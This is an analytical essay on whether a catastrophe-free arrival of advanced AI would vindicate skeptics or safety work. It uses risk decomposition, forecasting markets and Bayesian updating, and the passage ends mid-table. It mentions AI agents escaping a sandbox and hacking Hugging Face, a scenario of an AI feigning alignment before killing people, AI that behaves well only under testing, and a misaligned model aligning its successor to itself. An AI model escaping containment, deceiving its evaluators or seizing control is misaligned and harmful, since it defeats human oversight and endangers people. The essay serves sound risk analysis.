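# Whether an uneventful transition to advanced AI would vindicate skeptics or safety work

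## The dispute, and what "uneventful" and "vindicated" would mean

Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Some AI researchers, philosophers and people at AI companies have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Safety work means the research, testing, rules and safeguards that people undertake because of these warnings. Skeptics hold that catastrophe was never likely, or that developers would have prevented it anyway while building products people will pay for.

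An uneventful transition is one in which advanced AI arrives and comes into wide use without causing a catastrophe. If that happens, skeptics will say the danger was always small, and those who warned of it will say their warnings led to the work that prevented a catastrophe. Both explanations predict the same outcome, so the absence of a catastrophe can't by itself show which is right.

The argument has already begun. In *The AI vibe shift*, published in Freethink in 2025, the essayist Rohit Krishnan cited "the lack of ill effects over the past year" despite a steady stream of new models. Developers had trained models with more computing power than the threshold once supposed to mark the danger zone. Anyone could download some of them, and Chinese companies had released several with what he considered very limited safety training, yet no great attack followed. He attributes this to engineers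 making technology safe as they build it, since otherwise nobody would use it. A TechCentral.ie columnist goes further in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* and predicts that in thirty years someone will be writing about "the Great AI Panic of the 2020s".

PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) puts AI at the end of a list of scares that came to nothing, including acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug, a fault in software that stored the year as two digits. Its writer ran a party on the last night of 1999 and recalls no serious damage. Advocates of safety work cite the same list for the opposite purpose. They say that midnight passed quietly because programmers had worked hard to fix the bug, and that people who never saw the repairs decided the threat had been a hoax.

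### The older form of the problem

In the Book of Jonah, God orders the prophet Jonah to announce that He will punish the city of Nineveh for its wickedness. Jonah runs away, but eventually he delivers the message that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a paper on the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Dupuy holds that Jonah ran because he foresaw this outcome and did not want to end up a false prophet. Jonah's warning was self-defeating, meaning that it provoked a response that stopped the predicted harm. Readers of the story know that the threat was real, but people judging real cases don't have that knowledge. Someone born in Nineveh fifty years later would have known only that a foreigner was said to have predicted the city's fall and that the city was still standing.

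In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in English in 1984), the German-born philosopher of technology Hans Jonas urged people to practise what he called a heuristics of fear. A review in the Claremont Review of Books explains this as vividly imagining what a new technology might do to later generations, and letting that frighten you into acting now. A prophet of doom speaks to avert the doom, so Jonas thought "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" when things turn out not so bad. He added that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

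Jonas's point is fair, but it is weaker than it sounds because he says only "may". Someone who warned of a danger that never existed would also find that things turned out not so bad, and could also quote him.

Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* starts from the predicament of the prophet of doom, who is laughed at if the disaster doesn't come and gets no thanks if it does, when some may even accuse him of causing it. Dupuy borrows a parable from the German philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah, tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in, dresses as a mourner and tells the crowd that he is mourning them and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, so that Noah's prophecy "may become false".

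On the common-sense view, time branches, and someone who warns of a catastrophe to prevent it is claiming only what would happen if nobody acted, not what will happen. Dupuy compares such a warning to a radio traffic report, which steers drivers away from the congested road it describes. He objects that this view weakens the motivation to act, because people who think of a catastrophe as one branch among many tend to trust that they are on a different branch.

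So he proposes another picture, "projected time", in which the future is fixed. He then needs some way for people to avert the doom after all, and *Diabolical Diagramming* reconstructs it with three moments:

- At t1 the prophet speaks.
- The catastrophe belongs at some unspecified later moment, t2.
- The fixed point is a moment after that, t3, and the prophecy is that by t3 the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place.

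In Dupuy's account, the truth of such a statement depends on when someone makes it. The prophecy is true at t1 and stays true almost until t3, and during that time people who believe it have reason to build arks. If nothing has happened by t3, the prophecy is false from then on, though it was true when the prophet made it.

*Diabolical Diagramming* reports the scholar Benoît Pelopidas's worry that people who see how hard Dupuy's scheme is to put into practice may just hope for luck. It adds that everyone would have to agree on the same fixed future, including those who profit from the present course. Dupuy asks that a theory of time be consistent and useful, rather than true, and his may well be useful for getting people to act on a warning, as the carpenters did when they came to Noah's door. But it doesn't help anyone judge afterwards whether the warning was right, because at t3 a false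 alarm and a heeded warning look the same under any theory of time. The branching view is more useful here because it turns a warning into a claim that people can at least try to check, namely that without certain kinds of precaution, a certain kind of harm would probably have followed.

### The preparedness paradox, and a different paradox with a similar name

The preparedness paradox adds a psychological bias to the logical puzzle. People tend to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. For example, people who live behind a levee come to think their land does not flood, and they build on it.

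Many writers mistakenly call this the "prevention paradox". That term refers to an observation the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made in 1981, that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. For example, older mothers run a higher risk of having a child with Down syndrome, but younger mothers have most of the children with the condition, at least in populations where most women have children young. Rose's observation depends on the sizes of the groups and doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. The confusion spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used his phrase for the complaint that the restrictions must have been pointless because the predicted wave of infection never came.

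The preparedness paradox is the error of dismissing preparation that worked because little damage occurred. Applying the term to a skeptic's satisfaction after an uneventful transition therefore assumes that the safety work succeeded, which is the point in dispute. The opposite error is to credit the preparation whenever the damage turns out to be small.

### Raw, baseline and residual risk

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow when "the risk" is divided into three probabilities. For example, an office building with no precautions at all might have a 40% chance of being destroyed by fire within fifty years (the percentages here are invented). This is the raw risk. Electricians follow wiring standards because tenants, insurers and courts would punish them otherwise, which lowers the chance to 5%. This is the baseline risk, the probability of disaster with ordinary engineering but no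 safety work. Ordinary engineering means fixing the faults that a builder or developer would fix anyway for customers, profit or legal liability. Then a fire officer warns the owner, who installs sprinklers, and the chance falls to 1%. This is the residual risk, the probability of disaster given every precaution that people actually took.

Fifty years pass and the building is still standing. If the owner says it was never going to burn, she is badly wrong about the raw risk of 40% but not far off about the baseline of 5%. If the fire officer says he saved a building with a 40% chance of burning, he is taking credit for the electricians' work as well as his own. He can claim only the reduction from 5% to 1%.

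Read this way, Krishnan's Freethink essay is an argument about baseline risk. He writes that nobody would drive a car that turned right when they steered left, so somebody fixes the steering. He can grant a large raw risk without weakening his argument. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and probably the best-known skeptic, seems to make a different claim in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", which sounds like a claim that the raw risk of extinction was small to begin with. An uneventful transition might please both men equally, but their claims would need different evidence.

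In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, the commentator Richard Hanania (2026) thinks most of the alarming AI incidents have been roughly like crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking, then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) He is right that a test without safeguards doesn't show how much risk remains with them. But the analogy leaves open whether the seatbelt came from ordinary engineering or from safety work. That depends on whether the manufacturer would have fitted it without anyone sounding an alarm, which we can't tell by looking at the car. Similarly, an AI company that trains its model to refuse questions about bioweapons may be afraid of lawsuits, or it may employ people who read the warnings ten years ago. Probably both are true, so even the company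 would find it hard to know what it would have done without the warnings.

The three numbers need not fall in order, either. Pinker suggests that talk of doom may be counterproductive, and *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a 2026 essay, raises the possibility that warnings of extinction are sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety. If so, some safety work could leave the residual risk above the baseline.

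### What would count as uneventful

An "uneventful" transition, as the word is used here, is one without a catastrophe, whatever else changes. It could still put whole professions out of work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), similarly class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though both transformed how people live.

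On this definition, a transition could be uneventful and still be bad. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells his readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but also says that AI is already causing harm. Suppose that harm continued for twenty years as frauds and botched diagnoses, each too small for a front page, until the total exceeded the toll of a famous disaster. The transition would still count as uneventful, so long as the harms never combined into something a society could not absorb. This history would count against anyone who had promised harmless AI, but it would not support anyone who had forecast extinction. Marcus did neither, so his judgment would look rather good.

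A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, still leaves the transition uneventful, though it affects how lucky the outcome looks. People will not agree on which events qualify. Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face got in touch. Some readers saw a narrow escape, but Hanania looked into the incident and came away thinking that people were underselling the case for optimism.

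A slow loss of human control that nobody calls a catastrophe is even harder to classify. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question grouped disempowerment with extinction. So if people gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, the warning has come true, even if shops are open and incomes are rising. A permanent and severe loss of control should therefore count as a catastrophe whether or not anyone calls it one. This standard would be hard to apply, since the people making the judgement might depend on those same systems for their information.

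A transition that seems uneventful may not be over. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It delivers cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a Dow Jones index above one million, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, retells this as an example of what he finds incredible. Whether or not the scenario is credible, it shows that someone could have excellent evidence for declaring the transition uneventful at the start of 2030 and still be wrong.

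Skeptics can fairly object that this protects a warner from ever being proved wrong, because catastrophe could always follow a good year. Hanania asks in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, "How much longer do we have to wait for these things?" He is asking about growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life, but the question applies to catastrophe as well. He comes close to answering it elsewhere, when he says that new technologies nearly always carry risks and that the risks usually appear quickly. Railways, cars and aeroplanes, for example, killed people as soon as they were introduced.

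That is a reasonable prior for accidents. It is less reassuring about harms with a long delay (asbestos took decades to kill the people who worked with it), and even less reassuring about harms that depend on a level of ability that systems have yet to reach. No system could match people at most work during Krishnan's quiet year, so the year is evidence about those models but little evidence about a transition that had barely started.

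At present, nobody has the job of declaring the transition to advanced AI over. The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 because searchers had looked for cases and found none, and because the virus stayed much the same from year to year. With AI, each new generation of models reopens the question that the last one seemed to close. The parties with the most information also have the most at stake. A company selling AI systems would like an early verdict, while someone who staked their reputation on disaster would prefer to wait. Governments and historians are better placed to decide, but they would also need a test for whether the transition is over.

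The least bad option seems to be to agree in advance on a date, a level of ability and a kind of harm, instead of relying on one general declaration. People on both sides could check a statement such as "no catastrophe by the end of 2035, with systems able to do most jobs in wide use since 2030", though it would not rule out a catastrophe in 2036 or later.

### What could be vindicated

Saying that events "vindicated" someone conflates at least three judgements: that their probability estimate was right, that the policy they supported was reasonable, and that they are worth listening to. These judgements are separate. For example, insuring a house can be reasonable even if a fire was unlikely and never happened.

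Suppose a couple own a house worth £300,000 and pay £200 a year to insure it. The true chance of a ruinous fire is 1 in 2,000 a year, but the agent who sold them the policy told them it was 1 in 20. After twenty years the house is still standing.

The agent's probability was far too high, but the house still standing is only weak evidence against it. At 1 in 20 a year, a house has about a 36% chance of going twenty years without a fire (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). At the true figure, the chance is about 99%. A quicker test would be to look at a thousand of his customers over a single year and find one fire or none, when his figure implied about fifty. We can't run this test on advanced AI because there will be only one transition, or at least only one first transition.

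People do state such probabilities, some with deadlines. Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that, within a year, AI misalignment stops people from going about life normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, an estimate that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". If life is still normal in November 2027, that could count slightly against Shlegeris's estimate but could not refute it, because he thought that outcome four times as likely as the alternative.

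The couple made a good decision, whether judged by the true figure or the agent's, because a fire would have ruined them and the premium would not. Nobody calls the £200 foolish, even though the insurance did nothing to keep the house from burning. Safety work usually has two justifications, that it lowered the risk and that it was worth paying for given what people knew at the time. The second can hold even if the first is completely false.

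In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. There had never been any danger, but they were still right to check. The article uses the episode against today's warnings, arguing that when the feared outcome is extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it begins to look tolerable, however improbable it is. This seems correct, and it means that a verdict on a policy should consider how much the policy demands. A worldwide slowdown in AI development would need a higher probability of disaster to justify it than a few physicists'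 calculations, which took little effort.

Cheap precautions can be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, published before COVID-19, which warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. By the report's estimate, adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments would have been sensible to spend that much even if no pandemic had followed.

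The agent's advice was good, but nobody should trust his figures. A person's reliability depends on their record over many predictions, and it tends to vary by subject. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander reviews Pinker's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and finds that each time Pinker doubted language models would get much more intelligent than they were then. If the quotations are fair (Alexander is a party to the dispute), they count against Pinker as a forecaster of what AI will be able to do. He could still be right about whether AI will kill anyone, which is a different subject. Hanania applies the same distinction to the other side. He says the people who predicted that AI would improve very fast were clearly correct, but that this does not yet make them correct that it will transform the world.

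Prophets of catastrophe have a long and mostly poor record. John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) collects examples, including a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world "moving ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war. This record should lower confidence in such predictions, but they cannot simply be counted as failures, because a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Judging Morgenthau's forecast requires deciding how many years without a nuclear world war would count against it, and whether fear of that war helped prevent it.

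## Four explanations of a good outcome

If the transition to advanced AI ends without a catastrophe, four broad explanations could account for it. They differ over how high the risk was and what lowered it. The percentages in this table are invented, like those for the office building.

| Explanation | Raw risk | Baseline risk | Residual risk | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 1% | 1% | 1% | Skeptics |
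| Ordinary engineering sufficed | 40% | 1% | 1% | Skeptics |
| Safety work prevented it | 40% | 30% | 1% | Advocates of safety work |
| We were lucky | 40% | 35% | 30% | Neither side, though the danger was real |

If the danger was small or ordinary engineering was enough to handle it, skeptics were right that safety work was unnecessary. If safety work reduced a high baseline risk, the people who warned of the danger were right. If we were only lucky, they were right about the danger, but the work they asked for did little to reduce it.

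An outcome can count as lucky even if it had a 70% chance of happening. Someone who plays one round of Russian roulette has an 83% chance of surviving, and we still call the survivor lucky.

### The danger was small

Pinker seems to hold this view about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold part of it. The raw risk could be low because AI never becomes powerful enough to overwhelm people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit, and that chance accounts for most of the remaining error. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the prediction about forecasting.

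The group agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, then found a small number of "superforecasters" who did better, and forecasting sites later combined many people's guesses into something better still. This is a good argument against assuming that the limit is at the human level. It doesn't show how far AI will surpass people, or how useful better election forecasts would be to an AI trying to take over a country.

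In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. They don't claim to know that the raw risk is low. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled that out. If AI turns out the same way, nobody will have prevented a catastrophe, but the people who gave one a small probability won't have made a mistake.

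The AI Futures Project thinks this category is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast YR4 with nuclear war, where they think most of the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. But someone who knew the future would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and forecasters disagree widely about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also compares dismissing a speculative risk to some people's view in early March 2020 that a COVID-19 pandemic was unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions.

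The comparison with COVID-19 is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put a lot of effort into reducing the uncertainty. Their category also helps in judging an outcome afterwards, because it describes a danger that people could later discover was never there. But while astronomers had an orbit to measure, nobody knows which measurement would show that a much more capable AI is harmless.

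### Ordinary engineering sufficed

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument falls under this explanation. They imagine someone telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail long before it had real power.

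In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor include self-driving cars among their evidence that companies have a financial reason to be careful. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped cause these results.

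They treat deception the same way. They call the problem of an AI that behaves well during tests and does harm later "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say developers already test for it. Many defences also lie outside the AI. Email filters and browser warnings protect people from a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, and hardening power grids against hackers would also help against a rogue AI.

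Their own counterexample is social media, where it's very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a teenager's depression, so the company loses little by neglecting the problem. Ordinary engineering will probably work best against dangers that resemble car crashes, where harm appears quickly and people can trace it to a product.

*AN #80*, an older newsletter issue on why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention, adds a more technical reason for hope. Its guess is that AI systems will become easier to understand as they start to use the concepts people use, and that even a system ten times as intelligent as us would probably use concepts we can follow. People could then ask such systems to help oversee stronger ones.

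One of the AI Futures Project's two main replies is that the least careful people set the pace of adoption. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions once it was back. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the stakes are lower for a chatbot than for a power station, but the episode suggests that customers don't always punish carelessness.

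The other reply concerns how capable AI will become. The group accepts that monitoring and outside defences can work while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if it stayed there, but expects AI to go much further. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Spy agencies do face enemies like this, so they also work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal. The group thinks people will need the same assurance about a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, because no outside defence would contain it.

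Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want the safety community to "keep up the pressure on policymakers" so that governments don't rush to adopt AI carelessly. If that pressure helps, safety work will have contributed to the good outcome. Testing for deception probably also owes something to people who worried about deceptive AI before anyone had built it. Someone who counts everything a company now does as ordinary engineering will conclude that ordinary engineering was enough, even if safety work contributed.

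### Olah's scale

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be to align advanced AI. It starts at "trivial", goes through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics and computer science), and ends at "impossible".

These levels match the four explanations fairly well. If alignment is trivial, the raw risk from misalignment was small. If it is like the steam engine, developers could have fixed each fault as they met it, while selling the product. If it is like Apollo, it needs a large deliberate programme, so a good outcome would suggest that safety work succeeded. If it is as hard as P versus NP, or impossible, either nobody built the dangerous systems or we were lucky.

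The match is imperfect because the scale measures how hard the problem is, not whether anyone will solve it. A company in a hurry could skip an easy precaution. The steam engine comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because engineers learned to make boilers safe after many had exploded, and nobody could learn that way from an AI that killed everyone.

Hubinger (2025) uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks that if developers only have to train away faults they can detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end, and he doesn't expect us to fail, though we could. But he thinks the problem could easily be as hard as Apollo, and that we haven't yet seen much evidence against this.

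### Safety work prevented it

One of the clearest statements of this explanation comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current methods will be enough. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment.

Although he sounds like a skeptic, he says in a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment is on track partly because Anthropic's safety researchers are doing a great job. "If we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape," he writes, but he adds that the present level of investment seems to be working. So he thinks the baseline risk is high but the residual risk is low.

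He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, just as engineers learn from a bridge collapse. In his view, each new model will be only slightly smarter than the last, so none will be far enough ahead to take over, and an aligned model can help people supervise the next one. By repeating this enough times, people could safely build systems far smarter than themselves.

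Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned and that the present effort is working. But he worries that if developers used a misaligned model to help design its successor, it could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to a later, more capable model. He also thinks the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter objected that this depends on the unit of measurement, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line if you plot its logarithm. They didn't settle this, which matters because Garriga-Alonso's plan relies on each step being small.

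Other researchers in the Transformer article also describe a large gap between baseline and residual risk. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because their systems would have to be "millions of times safer" to reach the level people accept from nuclear reactors. If either man is right, a good outcome would probably require more than ordinary engineering.

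David Dalrymple's estimate is harder to match to one explanation. In January 2026 Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes any more progress on alignment. The new figure still includes the effect of past safety work, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without that work. We can't tell from it how much of the fall came from safety work and how much came from finding that the problem was easier than he had thought.

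Part of the alignment problem probably was easier than expected. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values, because the dominant systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Developers then began training models on vast amounts of human writing, mainly to make them more capable, and the models picked up a good understanding of human values. So part of the progress on alignment was a by-product of ordinary engineering, or came from a convenient property of language models.

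All of this evidence comes from models that people can still check. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

### We were lucky

Few people predict that luck will save us, since anyone who expects the residual risk to stay high has a reason to predict disaster instead. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed a great deal of philanthropic money to AI safety, comes closest to defending luck with what he calls "success without dignity". Even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, he gives people a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

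In Karnofsky's story, roughly human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy to align. Companies use simple checks, such as training one AI to look for dangers in another, partly to avoid lawsuits. Well-behaved systems come to outnumber dangerous ones and help people monitor AI development or find better alignment methods. Karnofsky expects all this to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, as he thinks most successful human ventures do. He thinks extra effort is especially valuable if the outcome could go either way, so he doesn't offer the story as a reason to relax.

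A man who drives round a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and meets nobody could be lucky in two senses. He was safe all along without knowing it if the police had closed the road, but he took a real risk and escaped harm if cars pass every few seconds. The luck explanation requires the second kind of luck, and much of the luck in Karnofsky's story is of the first kind. If alignment turns out to be easy, then either the danger was small or ordinary engineering was enough, and the residual risk was low whatever people believed at the time.

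A practical test of whether a good outcome was lucky is how little would have had to change for it to be bad. A man who crosses a road without looking and survives was lucky if leaving home ten seconds earlier would have killed him. Likewise, if a dangerous AI failed to escape only because one engineer happened to check a log on a Friday evening, a quiet outcome would owe a lot to luck. It would owe much less to luck if the AI had run into five separate safeguards.

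### What traders on Manifold think

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world changes course, started a market about this on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will have been. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly what "advanced AI" means here.)

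The copy of the Manifold market saved in March 2026 lists 559 traders, fewer than the 593 in the copy saved on 23 February, so the March copy probably shows older odds. The last column is an attempt to sort the main options under the four explanations.

| Reason for an okay outcome | Saved February 2026 | Saved March 2026 (probably older) | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something "just works", such as training an AI on human data to be nice | 19% | 17% | Ordinary engineering |
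| Progress is gradual enough for people to learn safely as they go | 18% | 8% | Ordinary engineering |
| Something wonderful that no option describes | 16% | 8% | None |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leaders' efforts work | 9% | 15% | Ordinary engineering or safety work |
| AI systems do the alignment research for us | 9% | 13% | Ordinary engineering or safety work |
| A tremendous effort, with enough delay, solves alignment first | 6% | 5% | Safety work |
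| Someone invents a different kind of AI that is easier to align | 6% | 9% | Depends on why they invented it |
| Early AI makes civilization saner and better coordinated | 5% | 5% | No clear fit |
| Worldwide coordination holds off powerful AI until people find another path | 3% | 7% | Safety work, by postponing the transition |
| An AI that nobody could align happens to want a good future for us | 1.3% | 3% | Small danger or luck |

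On the February odds, the options that fit ordinary engineering total 37%, and those that fit safety work total 9%. Another 18% is on options that could fit either. For example, if AI systems do the alignment research, which explanation that fits depends on whether a company used them because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted a more reliable product. Even the "just works" option is debatable, since it mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop.

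The option in which an unaligned AI happens to want a good future is also hard to classify. One trader who bought it argued that a broad class of superintelligent systems might come to value happiness, in which case the danger was small. But if only a few possible systems would, and we happened to build one of them, we were lucky. None of the other main options looks much like luck, so we can't tell from the market how likely traders think that explanation is.

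These odds are weak evidence, and they move too much for a single figure to be reliable. A December 2025 copy of the Manifold market put the odds of an unaligned AI with good wishes at 33%, and two months later they were at 1.3%. One trader said the odds were "very easy to move". Another called the market a Keynesian beauty contest, meaning that people bet on what they expect others to bet on.

That is a sensible way to bet when the answer may be decades away. Manifold traders gave a related question a 29% chance of ending without an answer. Someone also pointed out that traders can't collect if they're dead, but this affects every option alike because the market is only about okay outcomes.

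The options also overlap. Gradual progress, for example, could be why AI systems managed to do the alignment research. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, a companion market saved in May 2026, allows more than one reason to be true at once, and its results differ considerably from the main market's. Its 25 traders put "Huge alignment effort" at 49% and "Alignment relatively easy" at 41%. They put "Brakes hit", meaning AI was slowed down, at 52%, although delay and worldwide coordination did badly in the main market. The number of traders is tiny, but the contrast shows how much the results depend on the wording of the options.

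The biggest problem may be how the market defines "okay". Existing people must not die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future must reach at least 20% of the value that the best possible use of advanced AI could have achieved. That is an enormous amount, so a future in which AI turned out to be about as important as electricity, and people went on living decent lives on Earth for another thousand years, would probably fail the test. Yet that future would count as an uneventful transition, and it is close to what many skeptics expect. The market's definition therefore excludes many of the futures in which the danger was small.

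### Several explanations at once

Several of these explanations could be partly true of the same danger. Suppose the risk of a rogue AI started at 40%, ordinary engineering cut it to 20%, safety work then cut it to 10%, and no rogue AI appeared. Engineering reduced the risk most, safety work halved what remained, and there was still a one in ten chance that the two together would not be enough.

Different dangers may also need different explanations. Medical AI might have been safe because hospitals could sue. A rogue superintelligence might never have been possible. Attacks with engineered viruses might have failed because warnings about AI led suppliers to check who was ordering the materials. The power grid might have survived only because the people who could have used AI to bring it down happened not to try.

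A skeptic could be right that three of these four dangers were negligible and still have lived through a risky transition. Suppose that, after all precautions, the first three each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and the attack on the grid carried 30%. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 32%.

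## How far a quiet outcome should change anyone's mind

People who live through an uneventful transition can use Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising probabilities given new information, to work out how much the absence of a catastrophe should change their minds.

For example, suppose a smoke alarm has been silent for a year. If it works, the chance of that was perhaps 95%, because fires are rare. If its battery is dead, silence was certain. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is under one explanation, divided by how probable it is under another. Here it is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05 in favour of a dead battery. Bayes' rule says:

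*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

Someone who started the year thinking there was a 10% chance of a dead battery would end it at about 10.5%, because a likelihood ratio of 1.05 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1.05:9. A ratio this close to 1 barely changes the estimate, and they would learn much more by pressing the test button.

### The four explanations after a quiet outcome

Before anyone knows the outcome, each of the four explanations is a claim about the residual risk. Suppose someone thinks all four are equally likely and gives each a made-up probability of producing a quiet outcome. Each number in the last column is the product of the first two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of all four products.

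| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a quiet outcome | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 25% | 0.99 | 29% |
| Ordinary engineering sufficed | 25% | 0.98 | 29% |
| Safety work prevented it | 25% | 0.95 | 28% |
| We were lucky | 25% | 0.50 | 15% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The outcome makes luck a less likely explanation and barely changes the relative odds of the other three. The skeptics' two explanations started out twice as likely as safety work and end up 2.07 times as likely.

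The chance of a quiet outcome depends only on the risk that remains after safety work. Skeptics and advocates of safety work mostly disagree about the baseline risk, the risk without it. The chance of a quiet outcome is 95% whether safety work cut the risk from 90% to 5% or from 6% to 5%.

So people's conclusions will depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. The skeptic and the worried person below agree on all four probabilities in the first table but start with different beliefs.

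| Explanation | Skeptic before | Skeptic after | Worried person before | Worried person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 60% | 61% | 5% | 6% |
| Ordinary engineering sufficed | 30% | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety work prevented it | 8% | 8% | 45% | 55% |
| We were lucky | 2% | 1% | 40% | 26% |

The skeptic learns almost nothing from a quiet outcome. The worried person learns something, but mainly that the residual risk was probably lower than they feared. They now think luck is a less likely explanation, and they shift most of that probability to safety work because they already thought it the most likely of the other explanations. They end up more confident that safety work saved everyone, without having seen any evidence about what it did. Both people could feel vindicated without having made a mistake in the arithmetic.

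### Forecasts that a quiet outcome does count against

A quiet outcome is much stronger evidence against people who were nearly certain of disaster than against people who thought it less likely. This table compares pairs of rival forecasts of the residual risk.

| Rival forecasts | Chance of a quiet outcome under each | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 0.1% | 0.90 and 0.999 | 0.90 |
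| 95% against 1% | 0.05 and 0.99 | About 1 to 20 |
| 10% against 0.1% in each of ten independent periods | 0.35 and 0.99 | About 1 to 2.8 |

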